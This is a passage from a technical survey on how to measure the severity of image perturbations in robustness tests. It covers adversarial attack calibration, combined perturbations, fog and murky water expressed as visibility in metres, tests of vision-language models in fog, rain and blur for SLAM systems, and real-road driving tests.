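| Fog | 85.8% | 83.8% | 79.0% | 68.4% | 67.9% | 64.7% |

At the first four sizes, the trained networks' accuracy differed by no more than about 7 points between attacks. At the sixth and largest size, they classified 64.7% of images correctly under fog and 1.1% under JPEG changes, so that size is not equivalent across attacks, even by the method's own standard. Fog probably became strong enough to confuse people before it was strong enough to make the trained network fail.

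The formula also gives the large sizes little weight. For ℓ∞, the four smallest sizes make up 85% of the denominator, so a model that matched the reference at those sizes and failed on every image at the two largest would still score 85.

OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019), a summary of this research, warns that testing too narrow a range of sizes can reverse conclusions about robustness. In one of Kang and colleagues' tests, a network trained against ℓ2 perturbations seemed well protected from elastic distortion at small sizes but not at large ones. OpenAI also explains that the calibration uses strongly defended networks because attacks on weak ones succeed without using most of the change they are allowed. The resulting images therefore don't show how severe the limit is.

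When Kang and colleagues raised the training limit for ℓ∞ from 4 to 32, the score against ℓ∞ attacks rose from 72.1 to 88.1, but the average score against six other kinds of attack fell from 42.3 to 31.8, a decline that an ℓ∞ test alone would not have shown. A network trained against ℓ2 perturbations averaged 50.7 on those six. The training methods can be compared even if the attacks aren't perfectly matched, because each network faced the same attacks at the same sizes.

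Comparisons between attacks are weaker. If a tester chooses fog and snow sizes so that the reference networks are equally accurate on both, the results can't establish whether fog or snow is harder for networks in general. A model will seem about equally robust to both if it shares the reference networks' weaknesses, and more robust to one than the other if it doesn't. The sizes also depend on the training methods of 2019. Better methods would yield higher ATA values, which would change the sizes. Kang and colleagues recommend using the ResNet-50 values even when testing other network designs. This keeps published scores comparable, but the reference is still arbitrary.

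Researchers can also match perturbations by their effect on people. Shen and colleagues collected answers from 7,718 participants and found that different types of noise affected people similarly but neural networks differently.

### Combined perturbations

A camera in use may face blur, noise and poor light at once, but their sizes can't be added to give a total. For example, level 2 blur and level 3 noise don't combine into a level 5 perturbation. Even sizes in the same unit seldom add up exactly. Brightening an image by 0.1 and then darkening it by 0.1 restores the original if no values are clipped, and two independent layers of noise with an RMS of 0.1 each have a combined RMS of 0.14. Even when size is measured as a true distance, the sum is only an upper limit on the combined size.

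The order of the steps also matters. If a tester adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 and then blurs the image by averaging each pixel with its eight neighbours, the noise falls to 0.033, whereas blurring first leaves it at 0.1. Blurring first is usually closer to how a real camera works, because the lens blurs the light before the sensor adds noise.

*TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) describes each test by a list of levels instead of a total size. For example, (2, 4, 2) gives the levels of contrast, scale and blur, with 0 meaning no change. Three perturbations with six levels each, including 0, give 6³ = 216 tests. One has no perturbation, 15 have one, 75 have two and 125 have three. If the order of application matters, there are 916 tests.

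To avoid running every test, the researchers first consider whether the perturbations act independently. Suppose a model's accuracy is 90% under the first perturbation, 80% under the second and 70% under the third. If the perturbations act independently, its accuracy under all three together should be 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4%. The researchers use a chi-squared test to compare such predictions with measured results for pairs of perturbations. If the pairs fit, they consider it likely that all three together will fit too, though this doesn't follow mathematically.

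The multiplication works only if the model is right on every unchanged image. If it classifies 95% correctly and three perturbations don't reduce its accuracy, multiplying gives 86% instead of 95%. Using only images that the model first classified correctly avoids this error. The product can still be too low or too high if the effects of the perturbations aren't independent. If the images that a model misclassifies under blur are also among those it misclassifies under noise, it will do better on the combination than the product predicts. If it relies on sharp edges in fog and on good contrast under blur, it may handle each alone and fail when both are present.

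Arif and colleagues therefore predict the results of combined perturbations without relying on independence. Their framework runs all the tests with one or two perturbations, then trains a random forest, a statistical model made of many decision trees, to predict the rest. On four image tasks and one language task, it predicted overall robustness under three and four perturbations with an error of less than 7%, using 60% to 80% fewer runs of the model under test. Errors for individual combinations can be larger, because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel in an average, so a tester should still run the combinations that matter most for safety.

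The overall robustness score is the average accuracy over a set of tests, so it depends on how the levels are spaced, as an average over one perturbation does. The framework also lets users check the accuracy in a particular region, such as low blur with high brightness and medium zoom. For a vehicle that often drives out of tunnels into sunlight, that accuracy may be more informative than an average over all 216 combinations.

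## Fog and murky water measured in metres of visibility

Fog, unlike frost or frosted glass, already has a physical measure. Weather stations and airports describe it by visibility, the greatest distance at which a black object still stands out against the horizon. If a tester plots a model's accuracy against visibility in metres, an engineer can compare the curve with weather records for the place where the model will work. Severity levels from 1 to 5 don't allow this comparison. To add fog of a known visibility to a photograph, the tester needs a formula for how fog affects light and must know the distance from the camera to everything in the picture.

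### How fog changes a picture

Fog droplets scatter part of an object's light away from the camera. They also scatter light from the sun and sky towards it, which adds a grey veil that meteorologists call airlight. The standard model combines the two effects:

observed light = scene light × t + airlight × (1 − t), with t = exp(−βz).

Here z is the distance to the object in metres, and t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. The attenuation coefficient β, in units of m⁻¹, measures the density of the fog. If 10 metres of fog let half the light through, 20 metres let a quarter through.

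The visibility formula comes from applying this model to a black object in front of the horizon. The object has no light of its own, so the camera receives only airlight × (1 − t) from its direction. The horizon is so far away that its t is practically zero, and the camera receives the full airlight from there. The difference between the two, as a share of the horizon's brightness, is t. Visibility V is the distance at which this contrast falls to 2%:

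exp(−βV) = 0.02, so V = ln(50)/β = 3.912/β.

For a visibility of 50 m, β is about 0.078 per metre, so an object 14 m away keeps exp(−0.078 × 14) of its contrast, or about a third. An object at 2 m keeps 86%, and one at 50 m keeps 2%. The same fog therefore perturbs the back of a scene much more severely than the front.

When visibility is 50 m, some objects closer than 50 m may not be visible. A grey object with only 30% contrast against the horizon in clear air has 2% contrast at 35 m in this fog.

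### Thresholds of 2% and 5%

Meteorologists use more than one contrast threshold. The World Meteorological Organization's guidance chapter *Measurement of Visibility* traces the 2% value to Koschmieder, who established the contrast law in 1924. Others have proposed values from 0.77% to 20%. The organization's standard is 5%, which suits aviation because runway markings contrast less with their surroundings than a black object does with the sky. The formula then becomes V = ln(20)/β = 2.996/β, so fog with a visibility of 50 m at the 2% threshold has a visibility of 38 m at 5%.

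Weather records usually follow the 5% convention. According to the Met Office's *How we measure visibility*, the sensors at British weather stations report the distance over which a beam of light falls to 5% of its original strength. The American Meteorological Society's glossary entry *Meteorological range* also sets the threshold at 5%. A tester has to multiply a sensor reading by 1.31 before looking it up on a curve drawn for the 2% threshold.

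Changing the threshold only stretches the axis, so it matters mainly when a reader compares curves from two publications.

### Distance for every pixel

Driving simulators supply exact distances. Ordinary photographs don't record distance, so testers estimate it using a pair of cameras or a neural network trained to predict depth from a single picture.

Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, added fog to street photographs from Cityscapes, a collection taken with paired cameras. The differences between the two views give depths in metres, but with large holes and errors. The researchers repaired them in four steps:

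1. They discarded depth values where matching points in the two views had clearly different colours.
2. They divided each photograph into about 2,000 small patches and fitted a flat surface to every patch with enough valid depth values.
3. They gave each remaining patch the surface of a nearby patch with a similar colour.
4. They converted the depths to distances from the camera, calculated t for each pixel and smoothed the result, using the colour photograph as a guide.

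The resulting dataset, Foggy Cityscapes, still contains visible errors. *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data*, a 2019 paper that adds fog to computer-generated streets, attributes these errors to inaccurate depth. It also notes that depth maps commonly record the distance from the image plane, which is shorter than the line of sight for anything off to the side. For an object 45° from the centre of the view with a recorded depth of 10 m, the light travels 14.1 m. In fog with 50 m visibility, the object should keep 33% of its contrast, but a program that uses the recorded depth leaves it with 46%.

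Since βz equals 3.912 × z/V, the appearance of an object depends only on the ratio of its distance to the visibility. If every estimated distance is κ times the true one, a picture labelled with visibility V therefore shows fog with a true visibility of V/κ. For example, if the estimates are all twice the true distances, a picture labelled 50 m shows fog with a visibility of 25 m. This error rescales the visibility axis without changing the order of the models. Errors that vary within a picture, for example on reflective surfaces, cannot be corrected as simply.

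### Five models from 250 m to 2 m

In *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, Fauzan and Surya (2026) tested five small vision-language models, with 2 to 5 billion parameters, at different levels of visibility. They took 1,000 COCO photographs that contained a vehicle or another outdoor object and estimated the distances with the depth network Depth Anything V2. They then added fog at eight visibilities, each half the one before, from 250 m to 1.95 m.

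After adding the fog, the researchers drew a red box around one object in each photograph, so the box stayed clear. The models had to choose the object's category from four options, so random guessing would give 25% accuracy.

| Visibility | Qwen3-VL-2B | Qwen3-VL-4B | InternVL3.5-2B | Gemma-4-E2B | SmolVLM2-2.2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added fog | 99% | 99% | 98% | 96% | 85% |
| 250 m | 98% | 99% | 97% | 96% | 88% |
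| 125 m | 98% | 98% | 97% | 96% | 88% |
| 62.5 m | 97% | 97% | 95% | 94% | 86% |
| 31.3 m | 92% | 93% | 89% | 87% | 81% |
| 15.6 m | 74% | 74% | 67% | 68% | 54% |
| 7.8 m | 38% | 41% | 31% | 36% | 28% |
| 3.9 m | 25% | 31% | 24% | 28% | 25% |
| 1.95 m | 25% | 31% | 24% | 29% | 25% |
| Half-way point | 12.4 m | 12.1 m | 14.1 m | 13.3 m | 15.9 m |

The half-way point is the visibility at which accuracy has fallen halfway from its clear-weather value to 25%. For Qwen3-VL-2B, that accuracy is 62%, which is a third of the way from 74% at 15.6 m to 38% at 7.8 m. Because each visibility level is half the previous one, Fauzan and Surya interpolate on a logarithmic scale, which gives 15.6 × 2^(−1/3) = 12.4 m.

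The half-way points depend on the photographs as well as the models. In the typical photograph, the median distance was 13.8 m. If every object were twice as far away but looked just as large, it would look the same at twice the visibility, and the half-way points would double. The same models therefore might not work on a road at 20 m visibility, where the important objects may be 50 m away. The half-way points also depend on the scale of the estimated distances, which nobody has checked for COCO.

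The researchers capped all distances at 80 m, which makes the mildest levels milder than real fog. At 250 m visibility, anything farther than 80 m is treated as 80 m away and keeps 29% of its contrast, even sky or a distant hill that real fog would hide.

The strength of the fog also depends on how the software handles brightness. The scattering formula applies to amounts of light, but image files store brightness on a compressed scale, so Fauzan and Surya converted the stored values to amounts of light before applying the formula, then converted the results back. In their fog, with airlight at 0.8 of full brightness and visibility of 50 m, a black and a white surface 14 m away differ by 0.33 in light but by only 0.18 in stored values. Applying the formula directly to the stored values would leave a difference of 0.33 in those values, producing a clearer picture with the same β.

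### Controls and a yes-or-no version

To check that the models were using the picture, Fauzan and Surya replaced it with plain grey and kept the box. Accuracy was 24% to 30%, and it was 25% to 29% when they put the question and box on a different photograph. Knowing where the box was and which objects are common therefore hardly helped the models. Their accuracy at 1.95 m matches their accuracy on a grey image.

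An earlier trial with 200 photographs had failed this check. Accuracy on blank images was 11% to 16%, well below chance, because of how the researchers had selected the incorrect answer options. For the main test, they made each category about equally likely to appear as a correct or an incorrect option.

They also asked whether the boxed object belonged to a named category, using the true category in half of the questions. Accuracy on this task reached its half-way point in slightly thinner fog, at 16 to 21 m. In very dense fog it settled at 50%, because the models answered "No" to almost every question. The yes/no curve partly shows when a model stops reporting that an object is there, so it doesn't measure the same thing as the four-option curve.

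### Confidence in fog

Fauzan and Surya also examined whether the models became less confident as the fog thickened. They recorded the probability that each model assigned to its chosen option and asked for a written confidence from 0 to 100. At 1.95 m, four of the models were guessing but still gave their answers an average probability of 68% to 84%, and their average written confidence was between 61 and 100. SmolVLM2's probabilities fell along with its accuracy, but they were low even in clear pictures, and it never wrote a usable confidence.

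The researchers express the delay as a ratio, the half-way visibility for accuracy divided by the half-way visibility for confidence. An error in the overall depth scale affects both visibilities equally and cancels out. In fog, the probabilities of the four confident models never fell half-way to the level of guessing, even at the last visibility tested, 1.95 m. The lowest half-way visibility for accuracy was 12.1 m, so the ratio is at least 12.1/1.95, or 6.2. Confidence therefore lags far behind accuracy, but this ratio gives only a minimum for the lag.

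A fifth option, "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide", worked better. At 7.8 m, the four confident models chose it for 85% to 97% of the questions. The wording mattered for Qwen3-VL-2B, which chose this option 85% of the time but a plain "I don't know" only 53% of the time.

The test used one set of photographs, with only 600 of them for Gemma and 400 for Qwen3-VL-4B. Much larger models may have different curves. The test did not include people, so it is unknown whether they would still recognise the objects at 12 m.

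### Murky water

Water needs a separate coefficient for each colour because it absorbs red light much faster than blue. Fauzan and Surya used coefficients measured for pure water, which are 0.276 per metre for red, 0.047 for green and 0.0098 for blue. By the 2% formula, these correspond to visibilities of 14 m, 83 m and 400 m.

The test makes the water murkier by multiplying the attenuation coefficients for red, green and blue light by the same number, and it measures murkiness by the visibility in blue light. When that visibility is 31 m, an object 5 m away keeps 53% of its contrast in blue, 5% in green and almost none in red.

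Half-way points under water ranged from 20.5 m for Qwen3-VL-4B to 38.6 m for SmolVLM2. These are higher than in fog, but this doesn't show that water is the harder condition, because a visibility of 31 m applies to all three colours in fog and only to the clearest one under water. The models ranked in the same order in both tests, except that InternVL3.5 and Gemma swapped places.

The test also leaves out suspended particles, which make coastal water cloudy by scattering light as well as absorbing it. To bring the blue visibility down to 1.95 m, the researchers had to multiply the absorption of pure water by about 205. This keeps the colour balance of pure water, but real water that murky would have a different one. Researchers can use the axis to rank models under a blue veil that thickens with distance, but they can't use it to place a diver's reading of 5 m visibility in a harbour.

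### ImageNet-C fog in metres

ImageNet-C fog is a random haze pattern that does not vary with distance. Fauzan and Surya estimated how many metres of visibility each of its five levels corresponds to. For every photograph, they plotted each pixel's brightness with haze against its brightness without haze, and took the slope of the best-fitting line as the share of contrast that remained. They looked for the visibility at which physical fog gave the same slope.

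| ImageNet-C level | Average contrast kept | Median visibility | Middle half of photographs | Median visibility by the abandoned method | Qwen3-VL-2B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 110 m | 70–174 m | 128 m | 98% |
| 2 | 33% | 82 m | 51–132 m | 114 m | 98% |
| 3 | 28% | 67 m | 40–112 m | 123 m | 98% |
| 4 | 28% | 65 m | 40–112 m | 141 m | 98% |
| 5 | 24% | 55 m | 33–96 m | 152 m | 97% |

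The researchers had decided in advance to compare the standard deviation of brightness before and after adding the haze, but they abandoned this method. It made level 5 appear the clearest of the five, because the haze pattern has bright and dark areas of its own that add to the standard deviation. Suppose a photograph has a standard deviation of 0.20. A mild haze keeps 40% of the scene's contrast (0.08) and adds a pattern with a standard deviation of 0.06. The total is √(0.08² + 0.06²) = 0.10, or 50% of the original. A stronger haze keeps only 24% (0.048) but adds a pattern with a standard deviation of 0.10, so the total rises to 0.11, or 55%, even though the scene has faded.

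The slope avoids this problem because the haze pattern is unrelated to the scene and so, on average, doesn't tilt the line. The mathematical reason for the change is sound, but Fauzan and Surya hadn't planned it and adopted the slope only after seeing the other measure fail.

Visibility varies widely between photographs at the same level. The 90th percentile is 6.2 to 8.4 times the 10th, depending on the level. Differences in how far away the scene is can explain such a spread. Haze that leaves 40% of the contrast corresponds to a visibility of 13 m if everything in the picture is 3 m away, and 128 m if everything is 30 m away. Visibility fell steadily from level 1 to level 5 in only 52% of the photographs. Levels 3 and 4 use the same amount of haze and differ only in how rough the pattern is.

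The medians also describe whole pictures rather than the object in the box. In physical fog with 55 m visibility, an object 5 m away keeps 70% of its contrast. ImageNet-C haze at level 5 reduces contrast to about 24% at every distance, equivalent, for that object, to about 14 m visibility.

Averaged over models and tasks, accuracy varied by 2.2 percentage points across the five ImageNet-C levels and by 55.4 points across the physical sweep. Most of this difference arises because the physical sweep continues until nothing is visible. Between 125 m and 62.5 m, roughly the range of the ImageNet-C medians, physical fog also lowered accuracy on the four-option task by only one or two points.

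The comparison shows that a tester who used only ImageNet-C would have rated these models as robust to fog and missed the visibility at which they fail. But the same levels can be hard for other models and tasks. Zhang, Prasse and colleagues tested a concept-based classifier with far more than four classes, and it already lost accuracy at level 1.

### Checking the units of other fog tests

A coefficient can be converted to metres of visibility only if the distances in the formula are also in metres, as they are in several fog tests.

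In *FogDrive*, Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026) used three coefficients with exact distances from a driving simulator. Their stated visibilities of 165, 100 and 50 m agree with the 5% formula. *Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling* (2026) used four coefficients with distances in metres from paired cameras. The table converts both sets of coefficients, those of Foggy Cityscapes, and the range that Fauzan and Surya tested.

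| Fog test | β per metre | Visibility at 2% | Visibility at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foggy Cityscapes | 0.005, 0.01, 0.02 | 782, 391, 196 m | 599, 300, 150 m |
| *FogDrive* | 0.018, 0.03, 0.06 | 217, 130, 65 m | 166, 100, 50 m |
| *Enhancing Visual Perception* | 0.03, 0.06, 0.09, 0.12 | 130, 65, 43, 33 m | 100, 50, 33, 25 m |
| Fauzan and Surya | 0.016 to 2.0 | 250 to 1.95 m | 191 to 1.5 m |

*FogDrive* calls fog with a coefficient of 0.06 "dense", while *Enhancing Visual Perception* calls it "moderate", so a reader who compared results by name would be comparing different fog densities.

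Testers can also start by choosing the visibility. *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* (2026) sets it to 75, 50 and 30 m and uses the sizes and concentration of the droplets to calculate how much light the fog removes. The value of β for a given visibility still depends on the contrast threshold. At 30 m, β is 0.130 per metre with a 2% threshold and 0.100 per metre with a 5% threshold.

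Visibility describes what a camera records, and the same fog affects other sensors differently. A lidar measures distance with laser pulses, which travel through the fog to the object and back. In the densest *FogDrive* fog, an object 25 m away keeps 22% of its contrast in a camera image, while the returning laser pulse has 5% of its clear-air strength. Panwar and colleagues left the radar data unchanged because a radar wave about 4 mm long passes droplets of at most 0.04 mm with negligible loss.

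The visibilities given in one driving test don't fit its coefficients. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested Alpamayo R1, a model that plans a car's path and explains its decisions in words. They equated a coefficient of 0.3 (light haze) with about 500 m of visibility and 0.7 (dense fog) with about 100 m. Cutting visibility to a fifth requires five times the coefficient, but 0.7 is only 2.3 times 0.3. If the coefficients were per metre, the visibilities would be 13 m and 5.6 m.

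No single unit of distance can fix the mismatch, because 0.3 gives a visibility of 500 m only if the unit is 38 m long, and 0.7 gives 100 m only if it is 18 m long. The paper gives neither the source nor the unit of its distances. The program may have scaled them to run from 0 to 1, but then even the farthest object would keep exp(−0.7), or half, of its contrast in the "dense" fog. When the visibility is 100 m, an object 100 m away keeps only 2% to 5%.

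The average error of the planned path rose from 2.00 m in clear pictures to 2.06 m in light fog and 2.09 m in heavy fog. Because the fog coefficients have no stated unit, an engineer can conclude that the heavier setting did slightly more harm, but not that the model copes with 100 m visibility. *When and How Severely* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026), a follow-up on safety limits for driving models, reuses the same two coefficients, again without a unit.

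Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, openly use an artificial distance. They tested a network that finds drones in video, with ten values of β from 0.05 to 0.14. The videos have no depth data, so the researchers calculated a "distance" from each pixel's position:

d = √(longer side of the image in pixels) − 0.04 × (pixels from the centre).

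In a frame of 1920 by 1080 pixels, d is 43.8 at the centre and about zero in the corners, so the fog fades from the centre to almost nothing in the corners. Applying V = 3.912/β to these coefficients would give visibilities from 78 m down to 28 m, but these numbers would be meaningless because d isn't in metres. The value of d also depends on resolution, so at the lightest setting the centre of the full-size frame keeps 11% of its contrast, but would keep 28% if the frame were reduced to 640 pixels wide before adding the fog.

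The researchers describe the formula as a reproducible way to degrade images, not as a model of real distance. They repeated the test with the fog spread evenly over the frame. At a β of 0.05, the detection score, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.49 with even fog and 0.37 with fog concentrated in the centre, where most of the drones are. The size of the perturbation therefore depends on where the fog is as well as on β.

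The spacing of the fog levels also affects the paper's main conclusion, that most of the damage comes early and the steepest single drop comes at the onset of fog. The score fell by 0.194 between clear pictures and a β of 0.05, then by 0.095 between 0.05 and 0.06, but the first interval is five times as wide. Per 0.01 of β, the average loss was 0.039 in the first interval and 0.095 in the second, so the curve was steeper just after the first fog level than before it.

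For tests without real distances, the contrast that remains at the object is a more informative label than β. In the drone test, the contrast remaining at the centre of the full-size frames falls from 11% at the lightest fog setting to 0.2% at the heaviest. Even the lightest setting is a severe perturbation, because it leaves as little contrast as an object would have at 28 m when visibility is 50 m.

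## Rain, motion and light, and whether simulated conditions match real ones

Rain, motion and darkness also have physical measures. Meteorologists measure the rate of rain in millimetres per hour, meaning the depth of water that would collect on a flat surface in an hour. Motion blur depends on the camera's speed and exposure time, and light level is the amount of light, in lux, that falls on a surface. Testers usually simulate these conditions on recorded images, so the stated rain rate, speed or light level is right only if the simulation changes an image as the real condition would.

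Hefny, Dantu and Ko (2026), in *SLAM Adversarial Lab*, present a test program built around such units. It tests SLAM systems (simultaneous localisation and mapping), which estimate a camera's path while mapping its surroundings. They set three requirements for a realistic test:

- The settings describe a specific operating condition, in real units where possible.
- Effects that depend on distance, such as fog, vary with the distance to each part of the scene.
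- Testers can combine conditions, because two together may do more harm than either alone.

To simulate rain, the program adds a fog-like haze for distant drops that are too small to show individually, then calculates where nearby drops would leave streaks and draws them. The researchers tested rainfall rates of 3, 10, 50 and 200 mm/h.

### Motion blur in metres and pixels

A camera blurs an image if it moves while the shutter is open. At a speed of s km/h and an exposure time of e milliseconds, it moves

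ΔZ = (s/3.6) × (e/1000) metres.

A camera moving at 50 km/h travels 0.69 m during a 50 ms exposure. The blur in pixels also depends on where an object is. If the camera moves straight ahead by ΔZ metres, a point that starts Z metres in front of it and r pixels from the image centre moves outwards by r · ΔZ/(Z − ΔZ) pixels.

Suppose the focal length is 700 pixels and a post stands 10 m ahead and 3 m to the side. The post appears 700 × 3/10 = 210 pixels from the centre of the image, and its blur is about 16 pixels long. A post 40 m ahead at the same sideways distance appears 52.5 pixels from the centre and has a blur of 0.9 pixels, while an object exactly in the centre has no blur.

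In this formula, blur depends only on the product of speed and exposure time, so 100 km/h at 25 ms gives the same blur. In a real camera, the shorter exposure would also collect half as much light. Hefny and colleagues tested levels from 30 km/h at 33 ms (0.28 m) to 120 km/h at 100 ms (3.3 m). A camera can expose each frame for 100 ms only if it records at most ten frames per second, so the top level combines a high speed with a low frame rate.

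The simulation leaves out turning, which blurs near and far objects alike. A camera turning at 10° per second rotates half a degree in 50 ms, which adds about 6 pixels of blur near the image centre. For the post at 40 m, that is several times the blur from driving forwards. A result for 50 km/h on a straight road therefore doesn't apply to a bend.

The models in *CrowdCC* (2026) count people in photographs of crowds, so Hasan and Peng instead express the length of the blur relative to the typical spacing between neighbouring heads. An 8-pixel blur can merge heads that are 10 pixels apart but hardly affects heads that are 80 pixels apart, so this measure reflects the difficulty of the task more closely. But a given level of blur no longer corresponds to one camera movement.

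### Light level

Light is harder to simulate in physical units. Hefny and colleagues use a trained neural network to convert daytime images into night-time ones, but the converted images have no specified light level. Hasan and Peng multiply the exposure by a fixed factor, which is easy to report, but a darkened daytime photograph differs from one taken at night.

A photo taken in low light is noisier than a daytime photo darkened in software. If a pixel collects 10,000 photons in daylight, the count varies randomly by about 100, or 1%. In a hundredth of the light, it collects 100 photons and the count varies by about 10, or 10%. Dividing the daytime values by 100 in software leaves the noise at 1%. Streetlights and headlamps also brighten some parts of a night scene and leave others dark, while a multiplier scales every pixel by the same factor. A tester who knows only the multiplier therefore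 can't give the equivalent light level in lux.

### SLAM errors in rain, fog and blur

Hefny and colleagues tested three SLAM systems on 200 frames from KITTI, a collection of driving recordings. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) distance between the estimated and true positions, in metres, at the most severe level of each condition.

| Condition | ORB-SLAM3 | S3PO-GS | GigaSLAM |
|---|---|---|---|
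| Unchanged recording | 0.13 | 1.10 | 0.27 |
| Rain, 200 mm/h | 0.17 | 1.35 | 0.79 |
| Dirty lens, 150 particles | 0.13 | 1.46 | 0.28 |
| The same rain and dirt together | 0.19 | 3.8 | 1.05 |
| Rain, 200 mm/h, with blur at 120 km/h and 100 ms | 0.36 | 3.51 | 8.19 |
| Night with fog, 10 m visibility | failed | 8.54 | 3.15 |

Rain and a dirty lens together caused larger errors than either alone in all three systems. The researchers also conclude that night and fog together do more harm than either alone, but they didn't test night or fog separately, so the table can't show how much each contributed. ORB-SLAM3 used two cameras and the other systems used one, which may explain part of its lead.

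The program can also search for the point of failure by repeatedly halving an interval. For ORB-SLAM3 in night fog, with failure defined as an error above 1.5 m, eight trials narrowed the limit to between 21 and 24 m of visibility. The error was 28.3 m at 21 m of visibility and 0.3 m at 24 m. Tests at 50 m and 20 m alone would have left the limit much less certain. The search is reliable only if the system fails at every visibility below the limit and passes at every visibility above it. Otherwise, it may find one point where the error crosses 1.5 m and miss others.

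In a separate test, ORB, a method for finding recognisable points in images, tracked points for an average of about eight frames at rain rates up to 50 mm/h and failed at 200 mm/h. Hefny and colleagues call this failure abrupt, but they tested no rates between 50 and 200 mm/h, so the decline may have been gradual. ORB-SLAM3, which relies on the same kind of points, still completed its drive at 200 mm/h.

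### Whether error rises with the measure

One way to check a hand-crafted measure is to see whether error rises steadily as the measure increases. Unlike worst-case error, error under rain or blur can fall as the level increases, because each level produces a different set of images.

Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, made this check on a network that steers a car from camera images. They altered a recorded drive of 3,840 images at five severity levels and measured the mean squared difference between the steering commands with and without the perturbation. The difference rose clearly with severity for 32 of 42 camera perturbations. (Their results count 42, although their list has 41.) The other ten behaved in several ways:

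- Changes in contrast, zoom blur and high-pass filtering had almost the same effect at every level.
- Drawing detected edges over the picture had less effect at higher levels.
- Lightning and zigzag patterns had most effect at middle levels.
- Four others, including false colours, rose overall but unevenly.

If a curve of measured change falls as the severity level rises, the measure may be flawed, or the levels may not order the images by strength. The saturation levels in ImageNet-C, for example, first fade the colours and then exaggerate them. Random details can also make the curve fall, for instance if a lightning flash covers the road at one level and the sky at the next.

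The model can also cause the dip. A network trained on images with a certain amount of noise may perform better with that amount than with less. In that case the measure is sound, and a tester should report the dip as a property of the model.

Sometimes the performance score on the vertical axis is misleading. When Hefny and colleagues added dirt to the lens in indoor recordings, the average time for which ORB followed a point rose from 106 to 121 frames, although the number of matched points fell from 207 to 115. They suggest that the dirt hid areas with weaker points, which raised the average because the remaining points were easier to follow.

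To find out why a model improves at a supposedly harsher level, a tester can check whether the images themselves change steadily from level to level, repeat each level with new random draws, and test unrelated models. If all the models improve at the same level, the measure is the more likely cause, but if only one does, the model is. Even a steady curve doesn't prove that the units are right, because doubling every rain rate on the axis would leave it just as steady.

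### Results on the vehicle's hardware and on the road

Lambertenghi and colleagues also tested a lidar system that detects obstacles and plans a path around them. They measured the share of originally detected objects that the system still detected under each perturbation. This share fell as severity rose for all 31 lidar perturbations except two simulations of snow. Nearly half of the perturbations removed at most 10% of detections on average, but narrowing the field of view left only 23% at the highest severity.

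Testers can use a perturbation on a moving car only if it runs in real time. The researchers allowed 33 ms per camera image and 200 ms per lidar scan. On the car's computers, five camera perturbations were too slow, and 11 lidar perturbations exceeded the limit at least some of the time. One snow simulation took about 36 seconds per scan.

The researchers therefore wrote faster approximations of snow, rain and fog. These keep a laser point at distance d with probability exp(−αd), where α sets the severity, and add false reflections close to the car. On average, 77% of detections remained under the fast fog, compared with 95% and 88% under the two slower fog simulations. All three fog simulations used three severity levels, so "fog, level 2" doesn't refer to a single density of fog.

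In the road tests, the software altered the live sensor data while a Volkswagen drove itself along a public street at 20 km/h. The results often differed from those on recorded data. High-pass filtering barely affected the steering commands in the recording, but on the road the car collided at the highest level after completing 96% of the route. Simulated raindrops had eight times the average effect on recorded steering, yet the car finished the route at the highest level. The lidar system failed at all three levels of impulse noise, even though this noise had left 96% of detections intact on recorded data. It passed with random thinning of points, which had left only 74% intact.

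Across all the camera tests, the rank correlation between the effect on recorded steering and the failure rate on the road was 0.56. The correlation between lost lidar detections and failures was 0.40. On the road, a small steering error changes the car's position and everything the camera records afterwards, whereas an error on a recording doesn't affect the next image.

The order of the road tests could also hide failures. The researchers started at the highest severity and tried lower levels only if the car failed. Lightning and zigzag patterns had their largest effect on recorded steering at middle levels, but the car passed at the highest level, so nobody tested the middle levels on the road.

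Simple perturbations were still useful for training. After the researchers retrained the steering network on perturbed images, it completed all 12 runs with real mud on the windscreen, raindrops, low sun or wet ground, while the original network completed one. All the runs used one car on one street, where both networks had learned to drive. The results suggest that a perturbation can prepare a network for rain without closely resembling it. Simulated rain would have to match real rain much more closely for a result to be plotted against rainfall in millimetres per hour.

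### Calibrating simulations against real photographs

*You Cannot Photograph the Same Street Twice* (Tan, 2026) directly compares simulated and real conditions. It examines how vision-language models score streets for qualities such as safety, wealth and greenery. To measure the influence of weather and cameras, Tan applied 16 kinds of perturbation to 150 clear daytime photographs.

The comparison used 4,000 other street photographs that people had labelled for weather, glare and reflections. For each photograph, Tan calculated six statistics measuring haze, contrast, colour saturation, brightness, sharpness and the share of pixels near full brightness. Tan then used the differences between foggy and clear photographs as a profile of fog. On average, real fog shifted the haze statistic by 2.4 standard deviations and reduced saturation to 38% of its clear-weather value.

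Tan fitted the simulated fog's strength to this profile and obtained a scattering coefficient of 0.95. If the unit were per metre, visibility would be only about 4 m, so the distances in the formula are probably relative. The calibration gives the strength at which simulated fog looks like typical labelled fog, but not the visibility in metres.

The first rain simulation did not match real rainy photographs, which are softer than clear ones. It drew falling streaks, whose edges make an image sharper. Adjusting the strength of the streaks cannot correct this error, because they change sharpness in the wrong direction. If real rain lowers sharpness by 0.5 standard deviations and mild streaks raise it by 0.3, the mismatch is 0.8, and heavier streaks increase it. Tan rebuilt the simulation from overcast light, a partly reflective wet road, scattering in the air and droplets on the lens.

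Simulated glare had a similar fault that Tan didn't fix. It added a bright light source, which raised the average brightness, but photographs labelled for glare were darker than clear ones and had less contrast. Photographs with and without windscreen reflections had the same six statistics, because a reflection covers only part of the picture and an average over the whole picture hides it. A simulation can therefore match all six statistics and still look wrong.

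Whether simulated rain appears to match real rain also depends on which statistics are compared. Hasan and Peng kept the contrast and saturation of their simulated rain within ranges they had measured in photographs of real rain. Streaks that are too sharp could pass this check, because it doesn't include sharpness.

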